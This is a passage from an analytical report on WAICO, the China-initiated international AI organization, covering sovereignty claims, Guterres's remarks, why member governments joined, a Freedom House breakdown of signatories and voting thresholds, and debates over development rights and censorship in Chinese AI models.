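Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of national cultures, but he did not say outright that each state may choose its own approach to AI. China's position paper for a UN meeting in New York that month was more explicit. According to The Next Web, it says that countries have the right to "independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology. Costigan points to an initiative on AI agents from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which has a section on respecting different models of governance.

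WAICO is open to all states without political conditions, which appeals to governments that do not want to take sides. The US State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that signed its own statement on AI against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web reported on 19 August that the letter was still unsent and named neither China nor WAICO. Even so, China can present itself as the less demanding partner.

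In the same speech, Xi called for closer alignment of governance rules and technical standards, and for a global framework "at an early date". Both calls complicate the promise, because aligning rules leaves members fewer to choose for themselves.

The other complication is Taiwan, which is building a language model based on its own government data, traditional characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to depend less on Chinese models. This seems to be the kind of cultural diversity that Xi praised, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. Beijing does not recognize Taiwan as a state, so it could reply that only states have the right to choose. On that reading, the doctrine protects governments from foreign pressure but does not protect minorities or dissidents who disagree with their government.

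### What Guterres endorsed

In its report on the launch, Xinhua quoted Guterres as saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," which sums up the supporters' case. The quotation ended there, but in the UN's text of the speech, *Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2026), he goes on to say that the table "has now been built" through the UN's Global Dialogue. He was therefore talking about a seat at the UN, though a reader of Xinhua's report could easily think he meant one at WAICO.

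He supported much of China's case. He called WAICO a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative and described China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success". He said that a third of humanity was still offline and that developing countries needed affordable computing power, training and open models they could adapt. He also said that "human rights must be protected" and that governance should be anchored in international law, but he did not name a country or mention censorship. Xi's speech did not mention human rights.

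Guterres appears more supportive in the Chinese ministry's account of his meeting with Wang than in his own speech. In the account, he "fully endorses" the main proposals in Xi's speech and says that the UN will support WAICO in playing an important role. This is one side's summary of a private conversation, so it is weaker evidence of his views than his speech. According to the same account, he also called for balance between the UN's three pillars of peace, development and human rights. Wang also called for balance, but added that development in particular should be high on the agenda.

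More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building, and Guterres was preparing recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Graylin describes two views of how WAICO relates to these UN efforts. In the first, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN produces anything binding. In the second, WAICO's programme of training and access to computing matches the proposed fund so closely that the two could be joined.

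Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO would do, and so recommends engagement instead of a boycott. Other governments could seek observer status, take part in technical work on evaluation standards and connect WAICO's programmes to the UN fund. Critics of censorship could benefit, because observers could object to political tests before members adopted them. Graylin also acknowledges the sceptics' concern that cooperation with China on safety could legitimize its content rules.

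Well before WAICO existed, the UN human rights office urged governments to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human-rights law and to suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems. It made these recommendations in a 2021 report on privacy, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). They apply to WAICO's members as to other states, but they do not address the organization itself. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his praise does not settle the UN's future attitude to WAICO.

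### Why governments joined

Indonesia has explained its decision to join in the most detail. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, said that joining would ensure the country "does not fall behind in AI development" and let it contribute to international governance, according to ANTARA (2026), Indonesia's state news agency. In another statement, he said Indonesia would be a principal actor in the digital economy "instead of a mere market". ANTARA describes the decision as a follow-up to a 2022 agreement with China on the digital economy.

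The minister also spoke of inclusive and responsible AI, in remarks quoted in RRI's *Indonesia Signs WAICO Founding Declaration*. Indonesia had not yet settled what that would mean at home. Two presidential regulations, on AI ethics and a national roadmap, were awaiting approval when it signed, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape*. Indonesia could therefore bring its own rules to WAICO, but it was also at the stage when a government is most likely to borrow rules from others.

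Brazil was asking for a larger role for developing countries before China proposed WAICO. Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that international governance needed to represent those countries adequately and involve institutions such as the UN, O Mundo Diplomático reported. He also warned that leaving AI in the hands of a few could have serious consequences for democratic systems. His remarks help explain why WAICO would attract Brazil, though he was not giving Brazil's reasons for signing. Forum Macao, a body that links China with Portuguese-speaking countries, lists more equal access to AI and a stronger voice for the Global South among WAICO's aims.

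The technology group TICON Africa argued that membership would let African countries help shape international rules instead of relying only on standards written elsewhere. ITEdgeNews reports that the group also expects participation to help governments write balanced regulations that protect citizens. TICON Africa does not represent the governments of South Africa, Senegal or Kenya, which may have joined for other reasons, such as trade or good relations with Beijing.

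Authoritarian members give similar explanations. *Development under control*, from the Belarusian state newspaper SB News, quotes the country's communications minister on the chance to help shape the international agenda and take part in joint projects, and President Aleksandr Lukashenko on refusing to "blindly copy foreign technologies and rules of the game". Indonesia's minister could have said much the same, so a government's wish for technology and influence does not show whether it also wants to censor.

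These arguments all come from officials or industry, and they do not show whether the public in member states agrees. According to ANTARA, Indonesia's president ordered the signing at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, three days before the ceremony, which left little time for public debate. Ratification could provide more time, since Brazil, South Africa and Kenya normally require parliamentary approval for treaties of this kind. Legislators could ask what WAICO will do about political content before their countries are bound.

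### How many members are authoritarian

The table shows whether Freedom House classifies each of the 37 states that had signed by early August as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The classifications come from *Freedom in the World 2025*, which covers events in 2024. The 2026 edition may classify a few borderline countries differently.

| Category | WAICO signatories | Number | Share of signatories | Share of all countries |
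|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Brazil, Dominica, Lesotho, Senegal, South Africa | 5 | 14% | 44% |
| Partly Free | Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Mozambique, Pakistan, Serbia, Togo, Zambia | 9 | 24% | 26% |
| Not Free | China, Russia and 21 others | 23 | 62% | 30% |

States rated Not Free are about twice as common in WAICO as in the world, and states rated Free are about a third as common. "Authoritarian club" fairly describes the majority of members, but not the other 14, which include Brazil and Indonesia, two of the largest.

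If all 38 current members voted, those 14 could block a contested proposal by voting together. It would need 26 votes, and the Not Free states have only 23, or 24 if the unnamed 38th member is one of them. The 14 could also stay away and deny the meeting a quorum. But at a meeting of only 26 members, a proposal would need 18 votes, and the Not Free states could supply all of them. Democratic members would therefore have to attend regularly to have any restraining effect.

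This count identifies members that could resist political rules at WAICO, but it unrealistically assumes that each category would act as a bloc. Freedom House rates how people fare inside a country, so its categories are a poor guide to foreign policy. Pakistan, near the lower end of Partly Free, is one of China's closest partners, while Vietnam is a one-party state with a long territorial dispute with China. A freely elected government may also support a Chinese proposal in return for cheaper computing power, or because it wants to restrict online speech itself.

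### Access to AI as a human right

Supporters can also appeal to human rights. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the companion to the covenant that protects free expression, recognizes rights to health, education and the benefits of scientific progress, and calls for international assistance and cooperation to achieve them. If AI can help a rural clinic diagnose disease or a school teach in a local language, a body that provides it helps governments meet these obligations. China ratified this covenant in 2001. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so Chinese diplomats can accuse Washington of neglecting these economic, social and cultural rights.

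China has long ranked these rights first. In its 1991 white paper on human rights, it called the right to subsistence the most important. Wang's request that the UN put development high on its agenda reflects a milder version of this view.

Human-rights organizations reply that development does not justify censorship. Governments, including China's, accepted that principle by consensus at the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. The Vienna declaration says that development helps people enjoy their rights, but that a lack of it "may not be invoked to justify the abridgement of internationally recognized human rights".

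Most of the benefits WAICO's supporters describe do not depend on political restrictions. MAZU can warn of floods even if chatbots are free to discuss 4 June 1989, and Qwen answered far more political questions on American servers than on Alibaba's. Restrictions can also undermine development. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies with a fairly free press, because the public learns of shortages and forces governments to act. Deleting posts about the dam in Guangxi raises a similar problem, because people who live below a dam need to know why the last safety upgrade failed as well as when a flood is coming.

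Supporters can fairly respond that a ministry with little money may be choosing between a Chinese model with some political gaps and no model it can afford to adapt. For a crop-advice service, those gaps may hardly matter. But Gemma and Llama can also be downloaded, so those are rarely the only two options, and a buyer can ask for the Chinese model without the political filters. WAICO's contribution would have to come from training, computing power and a voice in negotiations, because the models were already spreading without it.

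### Official statements and the charge of censorship

Xi's speech, Wang's remarks and the November comments by foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun do not answer the human-rights criticism of WAICO or of Chinese models. Xi and Wang spoke before HRIC published its essay. Guo spoke about three months after it, but he was answering a question about ratification. According to Xinhua, he said that China wanted all countries to share the opportunities and benefits of AI and hoped more of them would join.

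In his speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably referring to American chip controls. HRIC could make the same complaint about Chinese rules that treat harm to the "national image" as a safety risk.

Chinese officials could make a more general defence based on sovereignty, that China's rules on political content are for China alone to decide. For those who accept that doctrine, this might answer criticism of what Moonshot's chatbot tells users in Shanghai, but it does not justify what the same chatbot tells users in other countries.
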